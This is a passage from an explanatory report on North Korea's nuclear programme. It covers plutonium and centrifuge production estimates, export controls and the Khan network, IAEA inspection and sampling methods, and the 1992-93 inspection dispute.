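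The stockpile may now be growing faster. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) describes how the reactor shut down for refuelling in August 2024, after about three years of operation, and began its seventh cycle that October. In August 2026 the IAEA reported signs that North Korea had finished another round of reprocessing, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). If North Korea was reprocessing the fuel unloaded in 2024, it could have added about 15 kg to the stockpile.

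North Korea also has a newer light-water reactor at Yongbyon, which began commissioning in late 2023. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the reactor could make about 20 kg of weapon-grade material a year. The institute calls this material uranium but must mean plutonium, because it compares the figure with the older reactor's output.

### Uranium from centrifuges

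The uranium route starts with the same ore, which North Korea mines at Pyongsan and mills into a concentrate. Chemists at Yongbyon then process the concentrate. For enrichment, they have to turn it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed.

A gas centrifuge is a thin tube that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum casing. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 collect near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre with a little more uranium-235. A single machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back.

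Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The formula compares the uranium that comes out with the uranium that went in:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste (called tails) and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V measures how far a batch has been sorted. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the batch approaches purity in either.

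Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, starting from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaving 0.3 per cent in the tails. No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so the plant needs about 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The values of V are 1.76 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed:

1.76 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) = about 193 SWU

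A plant with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year can therefore make about 41 kg of weapon-grade uranium annually. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The plant's annual output contains about 37 kg of uranium-235, or 1.5 significant quantities.

The same formula shows why civilian enrichment worries governments. Most of the work goes into the early stages, when the plant has to handle huge amounts of uranium-238. By the time uranium has been enriched to 4 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, about three quarters of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium is done. At 20 per cent, the share is over nine tenths. A country with a stock of reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one might expect from the percentages.

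### Lists of what not to sell

Article III of the NPT restricts sales of nuclear equipment but does not specify which equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier governments began meeting to settle this, with Claude Zangger of Switzerland as chairman. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published its list in 1974. The list is called a trigger list because selling anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

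India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that existing controls were not enough. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States, and had promised both countries that it would use them only for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the NPT, and neither had France, a major supplier that took no part in the Zangger Committee.

Seven governments, including France and the Soviet Union, met in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 included a trigger list like the Zangger Committee's. Members were also expected to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to customers that accepted safeguards. France cancelled its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan that year, two years after South Korea had given up a similar purchase.

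The group has since grown to nearly fifty members. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of its equipment legally, as ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the group added a second list for dual-use items, such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. It also agreed to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities, not only on the item sold.

But the Nuclear Suppliers Group is not based on a treaty and cannot punish a member that ignores its rules. It decides by consensus, and each government issues its own export licences. In 2008 the members exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, at American urging, even though the group was formed in response to India's nuclear test. Russia is also a member, and the Congressional Research Service quotes the American commander in South Korea as saying in 2025 that Russia was expanding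 its sharing of "space, nuclear, and missile-applicable technology" with North Korea in return for help in Ukraine.

### How North Korea got the technology

North Korea's scientists began training in the Soviet Union, its ally, in the 1950s, and the Soviet government supplied a small research reactor that started up at Yongbyon in 1965. The Soviet Union did not give North Korea a bomb programme, and IAEA safeguards applied to the reactor from 1977. But the training produced a generation of nuclear engineers whose knowledge could not be taken back.

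North Korea modelled its 5-megawatt reactor, which it started up in 1986, on Calder Hall, a British power station opened in 1956 that also made plutonium for weapons. Britain had published much of the design. The design suited North Korea because it needs neither enriched fuel nor heavy water. It runs on natural uranium, which North Korea had, and slows the neutrons with graphite, which North Korea could make. Carbon dioxide gas cools the reactor. The fuel's magnesium-alloy casing also corrodes in water, which gave the government a civilian excuse for reprocessing the fuel instead of storing it.

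Export controls had little chance of stopping North Korea's plutonium programme, since the country made most of what it needed itself. It had separated some plutonium before inspectors first arrived in 1992, though the amount remains in dispute. It later helped Syria build a reactor similar to its own.

Enrichment was harder, and North Korea needed help from Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta. The early trigger lists covered complete centrifuges more clearly than their parts, so his buyers ordered components from many European companies.

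Khan and his associates then used the same contacts to sell to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and front companies in several countries. The network collapsed after October 2003, when American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya.

According to *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* (Lair and Lewis, 2025), Khan bartered P2 centrifuges, copied from a Urenco model, for North Korean Nodong missiles. Pakistani officials have maintained that their government paid for the missiles in cash. Either way, satellite imagery shows a connection between the two enrichment programmes. Lair and Lewis point out that the first two enrichment halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long internally, the same as Khan's original halls at Kahuta.

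Khan is thought to have supplied only about two dozen centrifuges, and North Korea needed thousands. It had to buy materials and parts abroad and learn to make the rest. In April 2003 German authorities had a cargo of aluminium tubes bound for North Korea taken off a ship in Egypt, but other purchases got through. In 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a finished hall at Yongbyon and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year.

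### Could many countries do without Khan?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that many countries can build centrifuges good enough for a weapons programme without foreign help. He concluded that supply controls cannot be the basis of non-proliferation, and that better policing of networks like Khan's would not have solved the problem.

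Kemp bases his case on the history of the centrifuge. A small team of captured German and Austrian engineers helped to develop the modern version in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. One of them, Gernot Zippe, was released in 1956 and rebuilt a working centrifuge at the University of Virginia within about two years, with modest resources. A bomb programme can use simple early machines like these, though it needs more of them than of the efficient ones in commercial plants. The industrial skills required were rare in 1960 but have since become common. Kemp concluded that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. AI chips raise the same question of whether a determined buyer can learn to make them domestically.

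Khan's customers progressed more slowly than we would expect if centrifuges were this easy. Libya received designs and a large quantity of parts but never got a cascade working. Iran received its first designs in the late 1980s but did not start enriching on a significant scale until about twenty years later. Kemp's defenders can reply that the difficulty lay in organisation. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, for example, blames slow nuclear programmes mainly on political leaders who interfere with their scientists. That is plausible for Libya, but even then, a control that further slows a badly run programme has some value.

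North Korea had A. Q. Khan's centrifuges to copy, so nobody knows whether it could have built its own without them. But once it could make them itself, suppliers had much less influence over how many it built. Export controls seem good at delaying a programme, which gives diplomats time to change the government's mind, but poor at stopping a government that is determined to finish.

### What the plants produce now

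Enrichment plants are also much easier to hide than reactors. The reactors at Yongbyon release warm water and steam that commercial satellites can see. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) explains that a centrifuge hall looks like any other industrial building and gives few outward signs of what happens inside. The building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, dates from the early 2000s, but outside researchers did not publicly identify it as an enrichment plant until 2018.

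North Korea itself has released the best evidence about the inside of the plants. In September 2024 and January 2025, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among rows of centrifuges. Lair and Lewis counted the machines, compared the counts with the size of each hall, and assumed that each centrifuge produces about 4 SWU a year, the figure North Korean scientists have given. The last row of the table is one of three scenarios they calculated for a building then under construction.

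| Enrichment hall | Completed | Centrifuges | SWU a year | Highly enriched uranium, kg a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 | 15,744 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 10,496 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 |
| **Total in June 2025** | | **12,464** | **49,856** | **232** |
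| Yongbyon, new plant (28 cascades) | 2026 | 4,592 | 18,368 | 85 |

These figures imply about 215 SWU per kilogram, slightly more than the 193 in the worked example, so they allow for a lower tails assay or some inefficiency.

Kim toured the new plant in June 2026. Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* that construction began in December 2024, and that Kim said capacity to produce weapon-grade material had "more than doubled" in five years. His claim is roughly consistent with Lair and Lewis's table, in which the three halls finished by 2013 had a capacity of about 34,000 SWU and all the halls together, including the new plant, would have about 68,000.

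In its report of 28 August 2026, the IAEA confirmed much of this from satellite images and the state photographs. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026), the agency identified the new two-storey building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades. It also saw signs that the Kangson annex had begun operating in January. But it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade holds, how well they perform or how much of the time they run.

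Outside analysts disagree about how many centrifuges the new plant holds. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* summarises an analysis published by VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in checking compliance with treaties. The analysis estimates that the plant's 28 cascades hold about 9,184 centrifuges, or 328 each, while Lair and Lewis's figures imply 164 each. VERTIC concludes that the plant could add 160 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, nearly double Lair and Lewis's estimate of 85 kg, and bring the national total to about 375 kg.

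An enrichment plant's output depends on how well its centrifuges perform as well as how many it has. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert who counts about 4,600 centrifuges in North Korea's new plant and another who thinks the plant could make 100 to 200 kg of enriched uranium a year. Making 200 kg with 4,600 centrifuges would require each to do at least twice the work that North Korea has claimed for its machines. State media mentioned "more sophisticated technologies" at the plant, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, discussing earlier photographs, warned that pictures cannot show how much better a claimed new model is.

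In November 2026, Grossi reported an extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant. North Korea built the extension's exterior between mid-September and late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Grossi also reported that the Kangson and Yongbyon enrichment plants were still operating, that the 5-megawatt reactor was probably still in its seventh cycle, and that the light-water reactor had been running since April, according to 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026). North Korea finished the exterior of the Kangson annex in April 2024, about 21 months before the IAEA saw signs of operation there, so production in the Yongbyon extension may not start soon.

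There may be other plants. The Korea Times names Kusong as a third suspected enrichment site, and neither Lair and Lewis's table nor VERTIC's total includes it.

### From material to warheads

Analysts turn such production figures into an arsenal estimate by assuming how much material goes into each warhead and how much is still unused. In the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024), Kristensen and Korda estimated that North Korea had around 50 assembled warheads and material for up to 90. They later revised this to about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 90, making 90 the minimum instead of the maximum. President Trump's figure of 57, discussed in The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (2026), is close to their current number of assembled warheads.

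*North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a much higher South Korean estimate. At a forum at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul, Lee Sang-kyu, who heads its nuclear security research, put the arsenal at 127 to 150 weapons. He thought 115 to 131 used uranium and 15 to 19 used plutonium, and he expected about 200 weapons by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040.

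Part of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things. Lee worked from production rates and the expansion of the plants, so his 150 is closer in kind to Kristensen and Korda's "at least 90" than to their 60 assembled warheads. Most of the rest depends on how much enriched uranium the plants have made. The fissile-material appendix gives a range of 330 to 1,860 kg of highly enriched uranium at the beginning of 2025. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) gives a possible total of up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025.

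A rough calculation with Lair and Lewis's capacities shows why the range is so wide. The first row of the table below gives the result if every hall made weapon-grade uranium from the year after its completion until the end of 2025, apart from the Kangson annex, which probably started later. The other rows change one assumption at a time. A warhead built with exactly one significant quantity would contain about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, but a good design can use less, and analysts often assume about 20 kg.

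| Assumption | Uranium produced | Warheads at 28 kg | Warheads at 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All halls made weapon-grade uranium from the start | 2.9 tonnes | 102 | 143 |
| Kangson started ten years later | 2.1 tonnes | 76 | 106 |
| In addition, Yongbyon's first hall made only reactor fuel | 1.6 tonnes | 56 | 79 |

Lee's 115 to 131 uranium warheads would take 2.3 to 2.6 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium at 20 kg each, which requires Kangson to have worked well for most of its existence. Kristensen and Korda's minimum of 90 is compatible with a later start, or with some enrichment capacity going to other uses, such as the fuel that the light-water reactor needs. Nobody outside North Korea knows when Kangson began producing. VERTIC notes that the cascades in the photographs look like ones designed for low-enriched uranium. North Korea could still make weapon-grade uranium by feeding the enriched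 gas through them again, or by using other cascades that it has not shown.

The plutonium figures are a reason to treat Lee's estimate with caution. Dividing the appendix's 40 kg among 15 to 19 warheads leaves 2 to 3 kg each, which would be very little for a simple design. Lee must have assumed a larger stock, or more advanced warheads, than Kristensen and Korda's colleagues do.

Carelessly choosing the amount of uranium assumed per weapon can change an estimate of North Korea's arsenal as much as a disagreement about its centrifuges. A report carried by SpaceWar in September 2025 divided a South Korean estimate of up to 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium by 42 kg per weapon to get about 47 bombs. But 42 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity, when it is only 60 per cent enriched, as Iran's was. At 90 per cent enrichment, 2,000 kg would be enough for 72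 significant quantities.

The photographs have made the higher estimates of material more believable than they were in 2023, when the low end of VERTIC's range was 280 kg. An estimate of enough material for 90 warheads is probably too low by now, but North Korea would have 150 finished weapons only if almost every uncertain assumption turned out to favour a higher number. Sixty remains a reasonable figure for assembled warheads, though it is more likely to be too low than far too high.

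Estimates of the growth rate differ less. With the new plant at full capacity, North Korea would produce about 317 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year by Lair and Lewis's figures, or 375 kg by VERTIC's. That is enough for 11 to 19 warheads a year, depending on the design, compared with about one from the old plutonium reactor. Some of the uranium may go into reactor fuel or, eventually, a nuclear-powered submarine. After his visit in June, Kim held a meeting at which, according to state media, North Korea "updated the digits that are critical for our nuclear activities". Davenport reads this as a new target for the number of warheads.

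## Inspecting nuclear sites

Nobody outside North Korea can measure its enriched uranium. In most other countries, IAEA inspectors can measure the nuclear material using a set procedure. The procedure's failures have been at sites that governments hid or refused to let inspectors enter.

### From declaration to verdict

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an inspection works. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the government declares every facility that holds nuclear material, except mines, mills and certain waste sites. It also sends the floor plans, which inspectors check during construction and afterwards so that they know how material could leave the building. The operators divide each plant into areas and record what enters, leaves and stays in each one.

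Inspectors audit the accounts much as a shop takes stock. They start with the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. In a store of fuel rods the difference should be zero, because they can count the rods. At a plant that dissolves fuel and separates plutonium there is always some difference, because no instrument measures liquids perfectly. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, up to 80 kg is uncertain, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant therefore have to watch the process as well as checking the accounts.

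Much of the work is simple. Inspectors count items, read serial numbers and tip cans to feel whether the weight is right. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. If a container will stay shut for months, they put a tamper-evident seal on it and often point a camera at it. As long as the seal is intact and any camera footage shows no tampering, inspectors can rely on the last count instead of repeating it.

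Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, and it is hard to restore once lost. The IAEA has lost it for the highly enriched uranium declared at Iranian sites bombed in June 2025, according to *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*, a Vietnamese news report from An ninh Thủ đô.

When the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the government to explain. It may also measure the material again, sometimes with part of the plant shut down. Even false explanations can help, because inspectors can check them. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. If the answers do not resolve the discrepancy, the agency can request a special inspection, which covers places or information beyond its normal access.

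The last step is a report to the IAEA's board, which can refer the country to the Security Council. Inspectors can take this step without proof that a government diverted material, if they cannot verify that it did not. In practice, Baker notes, the agency tolerates many anomalies and saves referral for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious breach.

### Catching a diversion in time

Safeguards agreements aim for timely detection, which means discovering that a significant quantity of material has been diverted before the government could make it into a bomb. How long it would take to make the bomb depends on the material. Separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium are nearly ready for use, so the IAEA aims to detect their loss within a month. Plutonium in spent fuel still needs reprocessing, so the goal is three months. The goal is a year for natural and low-enriched uranium,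 which a country would first have to enrich.

Baker reports two criticisms of these goals. Modern centrifuges can enrich uranium faster than the people who set the goals assumed, and the IAEA has responded with some unannounced visits to enrichment plants. Critics also say that a skilled designer could make a bomb from an eighth to a half of a significant quantity. If they are right, a government could take enough for a weapon while staying below the amount inspectors try to detect. Inspectors cannot seize the material themselves, so a warning helps only if other governments act on it.

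The IAEA now varies its effort by country. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that staff list the routes by which a country could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They concentrate on routes that would take two years or less and on those that involve the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 the agency had drawn up or updated plans based on this analysis for 45 countries. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

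### How many containers to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every container precisely, so they choose some at random. Suppose a government has tampered with one container in ten in a large store. Each container an inspector picks has a 0.9 chance of being untouched. The chance that all 22 containers in a sample are untouched is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times:

0.9²² = about 0.098

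1 − 0.098 = about 0.90

Checking 22 containers therefore gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that the government has tampered with. A 95 per cent chance takes 29 checks, and 99 per cent takes 44. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material. If the government left the containers as they were until the next inspection, a second independent sample of 22 would reduce its overall chance of escaping notice to about 1 per cent.

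The government faces a trade-off in deciding how many containers to tamper with. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the government wants to take 8 kg. The table shows how many containers inspectors would have to check for a 90 per cent chance of finding one with plutonium missing.

| How the government takes 8 kg | Containers affected | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
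| Everything from each of 4 containers | 4 | 44 |
| Half of the plutonium from each of 8 | 8 | 25 |
| A tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 | 40 | 5 |

A government could divert plutonium by emptying a few containers or by taking a small share, such as a tenth, from many. To find a few empty containers, inspectors need to check many, but each check can be quick and rough. Detecting a missing tenth takes a careful measurement, but inspectors need only a few of these because many containers would be short. Inspectors do both kinds of check, so a government gains little by switching from one method of diversion to the other.

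The calculations are valid only if the government cannot predict which containers inspectors will choose, or replace missing material before the inspectors arrive. The IAEA therefore adds randomly timed visits to its schedule, with at least 24 hours' notice under the basic agreement. Some operators must also record each delivery on arrival and keep it in place for a set time, in case an inspector comes to check it.

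### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Random sampling cannot detect material in a building that inspectors do not know about. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, near Baghdad, and all of it was there. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The agency learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They found that Iraq had been developing centrifuges and building large electromagnetic separators. In these machines, magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more tightly and lands in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb but later gave the method up as inefficient, and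 few outsiders expected anyone to revive it.

After its invasion of Kuwait in 1990 brought international retaliation, Iraq also decided to take highly enriched uranium from its declared and inspected reactor fuel and use it in a bomb. According to Baker, it gave up only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

Negotiators built this weakness into the basic agreement when they drafted it around 1970. According to Baker, one explanation experts give is that negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. Governments also wanted to protect their sovereignty and industrial secrets. Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose, and countries without the bomb feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states eased that fear by volunteering to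 open their own commercial plants to inspectors.

The basic agreement allowed special inspections, which could in principle have covered a hidden site. But governments generally thought these appropriate only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation, which inspectors were unlikely to find because they had no right to look around.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol in 1997. A government that accepts the protocol has to tell the agency about much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. At Tuwaitha, the last requirement would have covered the neighbouring buildings.

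Inspectors can visit any of these places at 24 hours' notice, or within two hours when they are already on the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. They wipe a cloth over walls and equipment and send it to a laboratory, where analysts look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. A plant that handles uranium gas tends to release such particles, and their isotopes show how far the uranium has been enriched. Removing every particle is much harder than removing the centrifuges, which a government can do overnight.

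Inspectors' right to go anywhere has limits. Away from nuclear sites, they may at first take only environmental samples, and they can use other instruments if the samples don't settle the question. A government can reply that it is unable to give access, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at nearby locations or by other means. Governments can also decline the protocol altogether. The IAEA reported that, of the states with safeguards agreements, 144 had a protocol in force on 30 June 2025 and 47 did not.

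The IAEA draws conclusions about undeclared facilities only for countries with the protocol, and reaching those conclusions takes time. Baker found that for 2021, the agency was still working on them for 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol.

### Ninety grams

North Korea delivered its initial declaration on 4 May 1992, a year after the discoveries in Iraq and five years before the protocol, and inspections began that month. It declared a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon under the name "radiochemical laboratory". It said its scientists had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and had obtained about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

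Inspectors swabbed equipment in the plant and took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so analysts can use the amount present to work out when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991 rather than on one occasion.

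The mixture of isotopes was also wrong. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match, but these did not, which implied that North Korea had plutonium and corresponding waste that it had not declared. An IAEA fact sheet in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* describes this mismatch as the central inconsistency. North Korean officials had probably not expected the agency to analyse such small traces so well.

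But the samples could not show whether the plutonium missing from the declaration amounted to a few grams or to several kilograms, enough for a bomb. The waste would have helped to settle this, since its volume and contents depend on how much fuel the plant has processed. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, pointed out in the IAEA's record of the dispute that separating larger quantities of plutonium could leave many thousands of cubic metres of waste, which only a proper storage facility could hold.

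American satellites had photographed two places at Yongbyon that looked like such facilities, neither of which North Korea had declared. Workers had covered one with earth and landscaped it in the autumn of 1992. The other was a building that IAEA officials had visited on 14 September that year. They saw only the part above ground and, according to a file published by the IAEA, wanted to return and take samples from the level below.

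### The refused inspection

Blix raised all this with Choi, North Korea's minister of atomic energy, in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 1992. He relied on North Korea's earlier invitation to visit sites, which allowed the government to agree without appearing to submit, and did not yet ask for a special inspection. The two sides understood that North Korea would give the next inspection team, in January, the information needed to clear up the inconsistencies, but the inconsistencies remained.

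The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) reproduces Blix's account of what followed.

| Date in 1993 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Blix formally requests more information and access to the two sites |
| 25 February | The IAEA's board calls access "essential and urgent" |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT |
| 1 April | The board finds North Korea in breach and refers it to the Security Council |
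| 11 May | The Council calls on North Korea to comply |
| 11 June | North Korea suspends its withdrawal |
| 3 to 10 August | Inspectors return but can do only part of their work |

North Korea offered to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the two sites, even though the IAEA offered to protect any military secrets there. In its resolution of 1 April, the board reported the country's non-compliance and, in the words of the IAEA text, the agency's "inability to verify non-diversion", but did not accuse North Korea of making a bomb.

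North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before the three months' notice ran out, so its safeguards agreement still legally applied. Over the following months, it restricted what inspectors could do. Officials delayed the August team's visas and told the IAEA that it could only change the tapes and batteries in its surveillance equipment. When talks resumed in Pyongyang in September, North Korea wanted to talk mainly about the agency's "injustice". Inspections then stopped. According to the IAEA, Blix told his board in December that safeguards had deteriorated even at the declared sites.

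In May 1994 Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, warned the United Nations that his inspectors could not properly sample the fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported. The fuel was a second record of how much plutonium North Korea had made, and the loss of that record helped bring on the confrontation that ended in the Agreed Framework.

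Within months of their first visit to North Korea, inspectors used samples from a declared building to show that the government's declaration was false. Satellite images showed them where to look next, and they had a legal right to ask for entry. But they could not enter without the government's consent, which it did not give, and better instruments could not have replaced that consent. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had missed the nuclear programme for years, but after the war they could go almost anywhere because the defeated government had to let them.

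The Additional Protocol was therefore a good response to Iraq but only a partial response to North Korea. If North Korea had accepted the protocol, a request to sample the two sites would have been routine and the government would have had fewer excuses for refusing, but it could still have refused. Other governments did get a warning from the 1993 inspections, thirteen years before the first North Korean test.

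### How good the record is

Baker reviewed the history of nuclear inspection to see whether governments could verify agreements on AI, and was cautiously optimistic that they could. Baker noted that no country has acquired the bomb while in the NPT, and found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, in about fifty years and dozens of countries. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert material but did not carry out their plans.

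The agency's record of detecting secret work is much worse. Without the protocol, it missed hidden facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and South Korean purchases abroad.

Several governments that wanted a bomb built hidden plants, even though they had reasons to use the ones they already owned. This suggests that they expected inspectors to catch them cheating at the declared sites. Building in secret also takes time and money, so safeguards can slow a programme even when inspectors do not detect it.

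According to Baker, the combination of the basic agreement and the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but almost no country has tested it. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under the protocol, and it denies that it wanted a bomb. Inspectors sampled three suspected sites there and found processed uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. It is unclear how long after the work the inspectors arrived. Iran later stopped applying the protocol.

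The agency also depends heavily on tips. It has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, and its own routine work did not start the search in any of them. Intelligence agencies provided most or all of the leads in Iran, North Korea and Syria, while in Iraq the inspectors had special powers. The agency's suspicions about plutonium in North Korea did come from its own samples, but it needed American help to find the waste sites. It learned of a suspected reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it, and took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

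This dependence gives governments with good satellites and spies a large say in who comes under suspicion. The arrangement is still useful, because other countries find it harder to dismiss samples that international inspectors have taken and analysed than an accusation from a hostile intelligence agency.

Baker acknowledges that a programme kept secret well enough would not appear in the record. There are reasons to think few such programmes exist. A government that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know about its bomb, and later leaders may reveal what earlier ones hid. But Israel and South Africa did not announce their bombs, and these reasons are weaker still for a programme that stopped halfway.

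Inspection is cheap for what it covers. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022.

### Watching North Korea from above

North Korea has shown how easily a government can end inspections. In December 2002 it disabled the seals and cameras at its nuclear facilities, as the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reported. Inspectors last left the country in 2009, and the agency has since depended mainly on satellite images.

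Images are best at showing construction and heat. CSIS could tell from them that the exterior of the new Yongbyon enrichment plant was largely complete by early June 2025, a year before Kim's tour. At the light-water reactor, the IAEA saw a strong flow of cooling water from October 2023. In cold weather that December it also saw steam and melting ice in the river, and concluded that the reactor had started a chain reaction. Images can also show that a reactor has stopped. In 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security found that a lack of discharged water was consistent with Grossi's judgement that the light-water reactor had probably been shut down since early August.

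Reprocessing is harder to identify. Analysts watch the steam plant that heats the radiochemical laboratory, but workers also need steam for other jobs. When the plant ran for part of the summer of 2023, the IAEA thought the cause might be waste treatment or maintenance. In March 2023, the agency had seen that the soil and plants covering a radioactive waste store near the laboratory were gone, leaving the tanks exposed. Thirty years earlier, inspectors had asked for samples from waste stores, which satellites cannot collect.

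Centrifuge halls are even harder to identify. The IAEA identified the new one at Yongbyon by matching state media's photographs of Kim's visit with satellite images taken during construction, according to Reuters' *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*. It could do this only because North Korea chose to publish the photographs.

Analysts often have to start with a plant's floor area when estimating how much it can produce. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, measured a central hall about 95 metres long and 24 metres wide. If North Korea spaced the cascades as it had at Kangson, 24 would fit and could make 73 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. At the tightest spacing they thought possible, 32 would fit and could make 98 kg.

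Satellites are least useful for finding a plant that nobody suspects. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times, but he and the IAEA may count buildings differently. Financial News (2026) reported that Edward Howell, a North Korea specialist at Oxford, thinks there are probably more secret production sites. He could well be right, given how long Kangson escaped public notice.

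Nuclear tests can be detected from abroad because an underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country's borders. The organisation set up to enforce a global test ban runs a network of about 300 stations that monitor for such shocks and sample the air for radioactive particles. Baker notes that the network detected all six North Korean tests. But a country has usually made its fissile material by the time it tests, so detecting the test comes too late to prevent a bomb.

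The IAEA keeps a team ready to return to North Korea if governments reach a political agreement and Pyongyang asks for inspectors. In a September 2025 statement quoted by Reuters, North Korea told the IAEA that the agency had "no legal right" to interfere in a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. Returning inspectors would have to account for at least seventeen years of production, mostly from North Korea's own records.

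## The agreements with North Korea and why they collapsed

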